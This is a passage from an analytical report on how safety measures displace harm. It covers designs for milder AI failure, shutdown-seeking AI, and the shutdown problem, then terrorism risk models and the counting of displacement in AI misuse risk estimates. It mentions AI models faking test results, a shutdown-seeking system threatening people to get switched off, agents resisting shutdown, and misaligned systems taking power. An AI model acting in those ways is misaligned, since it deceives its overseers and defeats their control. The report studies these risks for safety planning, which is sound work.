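Survival could also take forms that some people would refuse. Greenblatt counts uploading (scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer) as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. One reader thought that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded and traded to aliens. A death toll can't capture that disagreement, and an analyst comparing extinction with loss of control has to state a separate value for loss of control.

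### Designing for a milder failure

Some researchers accept that alignment might fail and look for ways to make the failure less bad. This is also diversion, but they try to influence a misaligned system's goals instead of closing its routes to harm.

Under the principle of hyperexistential separation, designers should keep an AI system far, in the space of possible designs, from any system that would bring about a fate worse than death. If a system contained an exact description of everything people value, a fault that reversed the sign of its goal would make it pursue whatever people hate most. A system without that description might kill everyone if it failed, but it would lack the information to identify outcomes people dread more than death.

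Designers could give the system a decoy, but a system that could redesign itself would probably remove it. The decoy would define the worst possible event as the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper. If the goal were reversed, the system would fill the universe with harmless paper bearing the string, and a blackmailer would threaten to print the string instead of threatening people. The system would probably discard the decoy because it would recognize that nobody has any reason to print the string except that its own goal forbids it.

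The proposed alternative is to confine early systems to limited tasks and never teach them to distinguish death from anything worse. People labelling examples for such a system would mark both as "bad". The main objection is that this rules out teaching an early system human values in general, which some researchers regard as the way to make it safe. It may also be too late for models trained on huge amounts of human writing, which describes people's worst fears in detail, although a model can contain information about those fears without having a goal defined in terms of them. The principle also protects only against the worst failures, and its supporters concede that any system powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it.

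Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposes backup plans in case misaligned AI systems take power anyway. One trait it lists as worth preferring in such a system is a lack of spite, meaning the system doesn't value frustrating what others want. Another is slight concern for people, which might be enough for the system to leave them a small share of the universe.

A third factor is diminishing returns to resources, which would make a system more willing to settle. Suppose it can accept a guaranteed 10% of some resources or fight for all of them with a 25% chance of winning, and that getting all of them is worth 1 to it. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to what it gets, fighting is worth 0.25 and the deal only 0.1. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets, fighting is still worth 0.25 but the deal is worth about 0.32, so it should accept.

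Forethought suggests studying how training shapes the personalities of language models, and then choosing training methods that produce traits such as a lack of spite. This could work even if full alignment doesn't, because a lack of spite may be a much simpler property than obedience to human intentions. But researchers can test models only while people are in charge, and a trait that appears in tests may vanish once people no longer are. Models might also recognise the tests and fake the results. In one version of the proposal, a developer trains several models and deploys whichever tests best. Forethought calls this a "hail-mary effort" with a large chance of failure.

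The same document discusses surrogate goals, which are closer to diversion in the ordinary sense. A system adopts an extra goal that hardly affects its normal behaviour but gives anyone who wants to threaten it a less harmful target. If negotiations break down and the threatener acts, the harm falls on the surrogate instead of the people the system serves. This works only if the threatener believes that the system really cares about the surrogate, and if the system keeps the goal when it modifies itself or designs a successor. Forethought treats both conditions as open questions, and the decoy fails because of the second.

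### An AI whose only goal is to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose single final goal is to be shut down. Developers would put an obstacle between the system and shutdown, and remove it in exchange for useful work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. As long as the system couldn't hack, it would have to work to be shut down. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of attacking anyone.

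The nearest unblocked strategy is a problem for a developer who tries to block every harmful plan. Here the developer adds a harmless plan, shutdown, that the system should prefer to all of them. Goldstein and Robinson see other advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, so it should be easier to reward in training. A system told to make a thousand paperclips might keep acquiring resources to make sure it had counted correctly, but a system that has shut down can't act. Developers would also learn from a shutdown that the system had gained a dangerous ability.

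The main objection is that a system that seeks shutdown might manipulate people into switching it off. Soares and colleagues raised this in 2015, and critics of the newer proposal have developed it. If the system's task is difficult, doing something terrible may get it switched off much sooner than finishing the work would. Its threats are also harder to deter. If a system threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staple factory, people can switch it off, which it would want to avoid, whereas switching off a system that seeks shutdown gives it what it wants.

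Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers can change the incentives. Developers might respond to misbehaviour with only a slow shutdown, which removes most of the system's computing power but doesn't quite turn it off. Doing the work would then be a better way for the system to reach its goal of being shut down. Developers could also use shutdown-seeking systems only to test their methods, and then deploy systems with other goals, though Goldstein and Robinson admit that the deployed systems would lack the built-in alarm. Someone replying to the critics suggests committing to shut the system down as soon as it makes a plausible threat, which would at least remove its reason to carry out the threat.

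It is also unclear what the system would have to shut down. AI models run as many copies, and developers modify and retrain them. If the system defines itself narrowly, it might leave other copies or new programs running that don't seek shutdown. If it defines itself broadly, it might try to destroy every similar model, and Goldstein and Robinson note that this could lead it to try to destroy the whole world. They expect a shutdown-seeking system that builds other AI systems to make them shutdown-seeking too, because it would face the same safety problems as human developers. One critic sees no reason for the system to care what its creations do after it shuts down.

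Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives a more general reason these incentives are hard to get right. He proves theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Roughly, an agent that prefers a long life to a short one has a reason to resist shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference has a reason to seek it. Goldstein and Robinson deliberately choose the problem of agents seeking shutdown. This is probably the milder problem, but such a system could still kill people to get itself switched off.

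### Whether preventing small failures leads to a larger one

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, raise the opposite worry, that safety measures divert harm from small failures to bigger ones. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so if she gets it, she will die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones.

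They apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a serious failure, one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain. Suppose also that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the failure will be, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

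The certainty of failure does a lot of the work. If a measure reduces the chance of failure from 1 to f and makes a failure k times as harmful, it reduces expected harm when

f × k < 1.

If f is 1, any delay that makes failure worse is a mistake. If failure becomes ten times as harmful, the measure has to cut the chance of failure below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because safety measures depend on fallible people and machinery, and the last few errors are the hardest to remove, while destruction doesn't require precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that failure is certain.

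The argument also compares only first failures. A climber who falls at four feet may stop climbing, but one AI disaster might not end AI development. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the police should save the village.

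They add that the answer is less clear if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. By their numbers, the warning would be worth more than the village if it had a better than 1 in 15 chance of saving only the town, or a better than 1 in 215 chance of saving both the town and the city. Small disasters can therefore be valuable as warnings, although developers can also learn from failed tests and near misses without anyone dying.

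This argument is weaker against closing a mass-casualty route than against a measure that only postpones failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the cliff, which help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, and they accept that the handles might be a good idea. Pandemic defences are similar because they reduce deaths whether the attacking system is weak or strong.

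They still warn that measures meant to limit damage can change when failures happen. If harm grows faster than power, making the timing less predictable raises expected harm even when the average power at failure stays the same. Suppose harm is the square of a system's power. A failure at power 5 does 25 units of harm, while a failure equally likely to happen at power 2 or power 8 does 34 on average.

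Timing matters most when the system is diverted to a route that people are unlikely to notice. A system that can't release a pandemic may instead spend years gathering influence without alarming anyone, so people never get the warning that an early attack would have given them. A safeguard can provide that warning without the deaths if it reports the attempts it stops, as when a DNA supplier tells the authorities about a suspicious order.

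## How risk estimates should count partial displacement

Risk analysts often estimate how likely an attack is before deciding what to defend. If a new defence sends attackers elsewhere, that estimate is out of date as soon as the defence is in place. Terrorism analysts were arguing about this problem years before anyone built quantitative models of AI misuse, and some of those models have it too.

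### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 federal agencies into a Department of Homeland Security. National laboratories proposed that it use probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. For terrorism, the method often comes down to a product of three terms:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

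Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it succeeds. Vulnerability times consequence is the expected harm of one attempt, and threat stands in for the number of attempts. If an analyst values a defence by lowering vulnerability or consequence at the defended target but leaves threat unchanged everywhere else, the calculation omits displacement.

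The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula in 2008. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) restates his objection that the three terms can be correlated, and that ignoring the correlations can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose a power station has guards only in alternate months, and attackers know which. In an unguarded month there is a 20% chance of an attack, which would succeed 80% of the time. In a guarded month nobody attacks, because an attack would fail. The average threat is 10% and the average vulnerability is 40%, which gives a 4% chance of a successful attack per month. A second station has a constant threat of 10% and a constant vulnerability of 50%, which gives 5%, so it looks like the greater risk. But the true figure for the first station is half of 20% × 80%, or 8%.

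The formula can be defended by defining vulnerability as the chance of success when attackers strike, which is 80%. The product is then correct, but an analyst can get that number only by working out how attackers choose when to strike, and the formula doesn't show how to do that.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended probabilistic methods, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They also argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so estimating the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the chance of a natural disaster.

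Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the analysis. They imagine that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two, because the authorities will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He would then pick the middle one, making the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would prove correct, even a random one.

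Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know things the analyst doesn't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. Since an attack on B is more likely to succeed, the formula sets the probability that the attacker chooses B at 1, which makes defending B the best option.

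Suppose, though, that the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and turns to A. Defending only B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the defences saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The split is better only because it still protects people when the attacker switches. If his research could change the odds only slightly, he would attack B whatever he learned, and defending B alone would be better.

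Ezell and one of his co-authors replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. They objected that toy examples don't prove that Brown and Cox's own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

Brown and Cox are right about the general claim, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice, and a "first-order indicator" can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research for the view that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than chance, but this is too pessimistic as a general rule, because his later forecasting tournaments found people who did considerably better.

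In the same exchange, Ezell pointed to a Pentagon system for predicting international crises, which had an accuracy standard of 80%. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that a naive model could come close to this standard by relying mainly on past values of what it was predicting. Such a model would miss every new conflict and every end to one. An analyst who predicts next year's attacks from last year's has the same difficulty with displacement, which breaks the past pattern.

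### Attacker-defender models

The main alternative is to model the attacker's decision. In an attacker-defender model, the defender chooses a set of defences x, the attacker sees it, and he then chooses the attack y that does the most harm. If L(x, y) is the expected loss, the defender looks for

minₓ maxᵧ L(x, y),

the defences that make the attacker's best remaining option as harmless as possible. Threat is no longer an input, because the model works out where the attacker will strike.

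The two ports show how this changes the answer. In Brown and Cox's version, the attacker cares only about success. This example keeps their figures but assumes he wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences, and can't do any further research. With no defences, he would attack port B, with 600,000 expected deaths.

| Defence | Expected deaths if he attacks A | Expected deaths if he attacks B | His choice |
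|---|---|---|---|
| Port A only | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Port B only | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Both ports, lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

An analyst who assumes the attacker will still target B predicts that defending B will reduce expected deaths to 60,000. But the attacker moves to A, and expected deaths are 300,000. Displacement reduces the number of lives the defence is expected to save by 240,000, from 540,000 to 300,000. Defending both ports lightly is much better because it reduces expected deaths to 120,000.

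Some models add a stage in which the defender responds to the attack, for example by rerouting electricity around a damaged substation. Brown and Cox report that the US military evaluates infrastructure this way, by asking how its operators would cope with the worst attack an adversary could carry out.

These models can make displacement look worse than it is. In them, the attacker never gives up, always finds the most harmful target left, and has no aim except harm, an assumption that Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller noted often fails. In this report's terms, the displaced share is 1 and every displaced attempt goes to the worst available route. The models are therefore good for calculating a pessimistic bound but poor for estimating what will probably happen.

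Brown and Cox themselves recommend a somewhat more flexible approach, in which the defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what he knows and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss across that list is smallest. How cautious the result is depends on the list. If it includes the possibility that every attacker finds another mass-casualty route, the defender will plan for that case, however unlikely it is.

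### Dividing attacks by attractiveness

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, offer a compromise. They keep the three-part formula but recalculate the threat whenever a defence changes. Each way of carrying out an attack has a utility U for the attacker, made up of what he expects to gain from success, minus what he expects to lose from failure and what the attack costs. The share of attacks that take form i is

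Uᵢ / Σⱼ Uⱼ,

with each utility reduced if attackers may not know that the option exists. McGill and colleagues apply the same rule three times, to divide attacks among sites, among targets within a site, and among ways of reaching a target. As in the logit model, making one option unattractive sends attackers to the others in proportion to their existing shares.

Their example is an invented chemical plant at risk from bombs. They consider three ways to protect one of its storage tanks:

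| Measure | Annual cost | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better access control | $1,000 | $18,899 | $19,003 |
| Better detection at the perimeter, with warning signs | $2,500 | $18,899 | $19,248 |
| Vehicle barriers | $5,000 | $18,899 | $2,935 |

Two of the measures increase the risk because attackers shift to other methods. In the example, guards can often stop a person on foot but hardly ever stop a vehicle, even after detecting it. Better detection therefore seems mainly to discourage attackers on foot, who cause 1.5 to 5.1 expected deaths per attempt, and to make vehicle bombs, which cause 31.1, relatively more attractive. This is malign displacement, but it raises the risk by less than 2%. Barriers do much better because they stop the most harmful method.

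Even the figure for the barriers leaves out some displacement. It covers only bomb attacks on that one tank, but some attackers who can no longer drive up to it would presumably attack the tank next to it or a different plant. McGill and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation would have to include other targets.

McGill and colleagues' method also holds the total rate of each type of attack constant. In their example, there is one bombing every 25 years across all the sites, whatever the defences. This makes displacement between bomb targets total, because no attacker gives up, and displacement from bombs to other weapons zero. They concede that this is unrealistic, since determined attackers also change weapons. They suggest dividing attacks among weapons by attractiveness as well, but that version gives only relative risks because it doesn't estimate the total number of attacks.

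An analyst could fix both faults by adding other weapons and "no attack" to the list of options. Giving "no attack" a utility would be the difficult part, since it amounts to guessing how determined the attackers are.

### What current AI risk models count

The method Murray and colleagues published for the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025 is among the most detailed for estimating AI risk. It multiplies actors, attempts, chance of success and damage separately for each scenario. A scenario combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, their categories allow 560 combinations, from which they select the most important.

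Within a scenario, the method can represent some substitution. Suppose an attacker can enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each has a 30% chance of working. If he can try both, his chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Fixing the flaw lowers this to 30%, so in the model the repair removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 30. Murray and colleagues also include a "CHOICE" gate for options that exclude each other. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but doing both would raise the risk of exposure. An analyst who blocks one option can then assign the attackers who would have used it to the other.

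No such gate connects one scenario to another, so closing one scenario leaves the number of actors in the others unchanged. Treating the fall in risk in the closed scenario as the safeguard's total benefit therefore assumes that the displaced share is 0. Murray and colleagues don't claim to measure the total. They say that a single figure for overall risk would be ideal for decision-makers, but that they gave up some breadth to make each scenario detailed enough to estimate.

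The method also doesn't adjust the number of actors when the chance of success changes. Murray and colleagues admit that more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to work. Unlike leaving out displacement, this omission understates a safeguard's benefit, because it ignores people who abandon the route once their chances fall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make one attempt with a 10% chance of doing $1 million in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million. A safeguard halves the chance of success, so the model's estimated saving is $5 million. But 30 attackers also leave the route, which reduces the expected loss there to $3.5 million, and 20 of them switch to attacks with an expected loss of $80,000 each, which adds $1.6 million elsewhere. The true saving is $4.9 million. The model omits both the departures and the new attacks, and these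 errors nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen. If all 30 had given up, the saving would have been $6.5 million, and if the 20 had switched to attacks with an expected loss of $200,000 each, it would have been $2.5 million.

SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine scenarios and estimates an expected annual loss for each. Displacement would fit naturally into some of them. Two cover ransomware attacks by the same kind of criminal, one on small companies and the other on large ones, and another two cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The study pairs them to see whether AI helps attackers take on bigger targets. An analyst could use the same pairs to ask, for example, how many gangs would move to small companies if large ones improved their defences.

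The study also gives the real example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which was known for both encrypting victims' files and stealing copies but increasingly just steals the data. The study treats changes like this as a reason to keep revising the models. Revised models would account for displacement only after it had happened, which is too late to help decide whether to adopt a safeguard.

### The misuse safety case

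*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* models a single route in more detail. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Risk without safeguards is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce risk by using up that time. If a novice will spend 100 days and loses 60 of them to getting round the safeguards, his chance of success is what it would have been after 40 days with an unprotected model.

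The formula assumes the same number of attempts with and without safeguards, so it has no term for a novice who is put off and does something else. If ten novices each had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people in a biological attack and safeguards reduced that chance to 0.4%, expected deaths would fall from 10,000 to 4,000. If five of the ten switched to conventional attacks with 8 expected deaths each, the total would be 2,040, including 40 from the conventional attacks. The formula would then understate the benefit of safeguards, because it would still count those five as attempting biological attacks.

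The omission matters less when a developer uses the safety case for its intended purpose, which is to argue that releasing an AI model with safeguards adds little risk compared with not releasing it. If the safeguards worked perfectly, attackers would be in the same position as if the model had not been released, and any conventional attacks they carried out would have happened anyway. But an estimate of how much harm the safeguards prevent, compared with releasing the model without them, has to count displacement.

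The safety case also assumes that the model can raise risk above the chosen threshold only by helping novices along the route the safety case examines. This assumption is about what the model can do, and someone who switches from a biological weapon to a lorry doesn't need the model. The assumption can therefore be true even if the safety case doesn't count his attack.

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) turns capability test results into risk estimates. As Murray and colleagues describe the approach, one might suppose that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic. The probability of an epidemic is useful for judging how dangerous a model is, but it does not measure deaths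 from other weapons. Anyone who uses it to value a safeguard therefore has to estimate separately what blocked attackers would do.

### Assuming perfect substitution

The opposite error is to assume that something else will replace whatever is blocked. A US appeals court considered an example in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (Tenth Circuit, 2017). The bureau had approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two very large mines. The law required it to compare the environmental effects of granting and refusing the leases. The bureau concluded that refusal would not change national carbon emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

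The court rejected this assumption of perfect substitution as irrational and unsupported by the evidence before the bureau. Removing so much cheap coal from the market would tend to raise its price, and power companies would then burn less of it. The court sent the decision back to the bureau but didn't cancel the leases.

The bureau had in effect set both d·m and r at 1. Suppose that for every 100 tonnes left in the ground, other mines would produce 80, and power companies would replace the remaining 20 with natural gas, which emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. The retained benefit is 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 10%. Even 10% of the emissions from two of the country's largest mines is a lot of carbon dioxide. Emissions could fall even if other sources replaced all the lost electricity, because some of those sources are cleaner.

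The ruling concerns environmental law, and attackers don't respond to prices as power companies do. But people who object that "they will just do something else" are assuming full substitution, as the bureau did, usually with less evidence. An analyst who assumes that nobody switches needs evidence equally. When the evidence is poor, the sensible course is to calculate the estimate for a range of displaced shares and see whether the decision changes.

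### A procedure

An analyst can count partial displacement without replacing existing risk models:

1. List the routes open to someone whose attempt is blocked. These should include other mass-casualty routes, less severe attacks, continuing on the same route without AI, and giving up.
2. Divide the actors into groups by capability, and estimate for each group how many attempts the safeguard would block and how much harm each would have done.
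3. For each group, estimate what share would move to each of the other routes, how many new attempts they would make, and the expected harm of each. The shares should be ranges.
4. Add up the results for all groups, and report the gross reduction in harm, the net reduction, the net reduction if nobody switched and if everybody did, and the break-even point.

The gross reduction is the harm avoided before subtracting substitutes. For a group g, with Bg blocked attempts that each had expected harm hg, the net reduction is

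Bg × (hg − Σⱼ dgj·mgj·hgj),

where dgj, mgj and hgj are the displaced share, the replacement attempts and the expected harm per new attempt for that group on route j. This is the retained-benefit formula applied to one group at a time and expressed in deaths instead of as a fraction. People who stay on the blocked route, alone or with an open-weight model, again need a separate term.

In SaferAI's method, the analyst would move actors between scenarios. If a safeguard removes 20 actors from one scenario and an estimated quarter of them would turn to another, the second scenario gains five actors. Murray and colleagues already allow a factor such as an attacker's skill to influence several steps of an attack. If analysts also carried that skill level over to the attacker's new scenario, they would not model a state laboratory as a beginner when it changed weapons.

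### Why capability groups matter

Brown and Cox show what can go wrong when an analyst pools attackers of different ability. In their invented data, elite and ordinary attackers have each tried two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

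Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B than with A. The bottom row shows A succeeding about four times as often as B only because most of the people who tried B were ordinary attackers. A defender who relied on that row might mistakenly want to push attackers from A to B.

If all 1,100 people who chose A had to use B instead, the pooled rate predicts about 120 successes where there had been 505. Using each group's own rate gives about 919, nearly all of them by elite attackers. The analyst would expect harm to fall by three quarters, and it would rise by four fifths. (The elite success rate with B comes from only 11 attempts, so with real data of this kind the true figure could be a good deal lower.)

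The same thing can happen with AI misuse. If most people who have used a less severe route were unskilled, its past harm will understate the harm that capable attackers would cause if a safeguard diverted them to it.

### The procedure with two groups

Suppose ten people each attempt a biological attack with help from an AI model. Eight are weak attackers, with 10 expected deaths per attempt. If a safeguard stopped them, four would give up and four would each make one conventional attempt, with 8 expected deaths per attempt. The other two are capable attackers, with 5,000 expected deaths per attempt. If stopped, both would each make one conventional attempt, with 50 expected deaths per attempt. These numbers are invented.

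| Group | Blocked attempts | Gross reduction | Substitute attempts | Deaths from substitutes | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | 80 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| Capable | 2 | 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 9,900 |
| All | 10 | 10,080 | 6 | 132 | 9,948 |

A safeguard that stops all ten keeps 98.7% of its gross benefit. The share is higher for the capable group (99%) than for the weak group (60%), even though everyone in the capable group switches and half of the weak group gives up.

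Now suppose that the safeguard stops only the eight weak attackers, because the capable ones find a way around it. The net reduction is 48 deaths. An analyst working from averages would take the mean of 1,008 expected deaths across all ten attempts and calculate that blocking eight of them avoids 8,064. Six in ten attackers switch, and their substitutes cause 22 deaths on average, so the analyst would subtract about 106 and report a net reduction of about 7,960, which is more than 160 times the correct figure.

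This mistake is easy to make because stopping 80% of attempts sounds good, even though the safeguard here achieves less than 0.5% of the possible benefit. Safeguards are more likely to stop weak attackers than capable ones. In this example, raising the chance of stopping the two capable attackers by one percentage point prevents 99 expected deaths, about twice as many as stopping all eight weak ones. A developer should therefore report how well its safeguards work against each group rather than a single blocking rate.

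### Bounds and break-even points

The displaced shares in the example are guesses, so the analyst should also report what happens at the extremes:

| Attempts blocked | Net reduction if nobody switches | Best estimate | Net reduction if everybody switches | Substitute attempts per blocked attempt for full offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attackers only | 80 | 48 | 16 | 1.25 |
| Capable attackers only | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 |
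| All ten | 10,080 | 9,948 | 9,916 | – |

The last column, h₁ / h₂, is the value of d·m at which substitutes cancel the benefit. Blocking the weak group reduces harm even if everyone switches, as long as each makes only one attempt. But the margin is small. If the half who switch made three attempts each, d·m would be 1.5 and blocking the group would add 16 expected deaths. In the capable group, each attacker would have to make 100 conventional attempts to cancel the benefit. When the safeguard stops both groups, harm from substitutes would have to be about 76 times the best estimate to do so.

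The bounds at d = 0 and d = 1 therefore hold only for a given number of attempts and choice of route. The choice of route matters most for the capable group. Suppose the analyst puts each capable attacker's chance of finding a second mass-casualty route as dangerous as the first at anywhere from 0 to 40%. At 40%, the substitutes cause 4,060 expected deaths instead of 100, and the net reduction from stopping all ten attackers falls from 9,948 to 5,988. If both capable attackers were certain to find that route and all the weak ones switched to conventional attacks, the net reduction would be only 16. An attacker-defender model would give this figure because it assumes that attackers always find the worst route left.

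Analysts should give the bound for both the expected route and the worst plausible one, and label each. Brown and Cox warn that attackers can use the defender's analysis, and a published table of the least protected routes could help them do so. A developer could instead publish the totals and the method, and show the details by route only to a regulator or an outside auditor.

The ranges also show where better information would help. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. In the example, learning exactly how many weak attackers would switch could change the total by at most 64 deaths, but each additional 10 percentage points in the chance that capable attackers find a second mass-casualty route means 990 more deaths. That chance could determine whether the safeguard is worth its cost and whether the developer should extend it to the second route.
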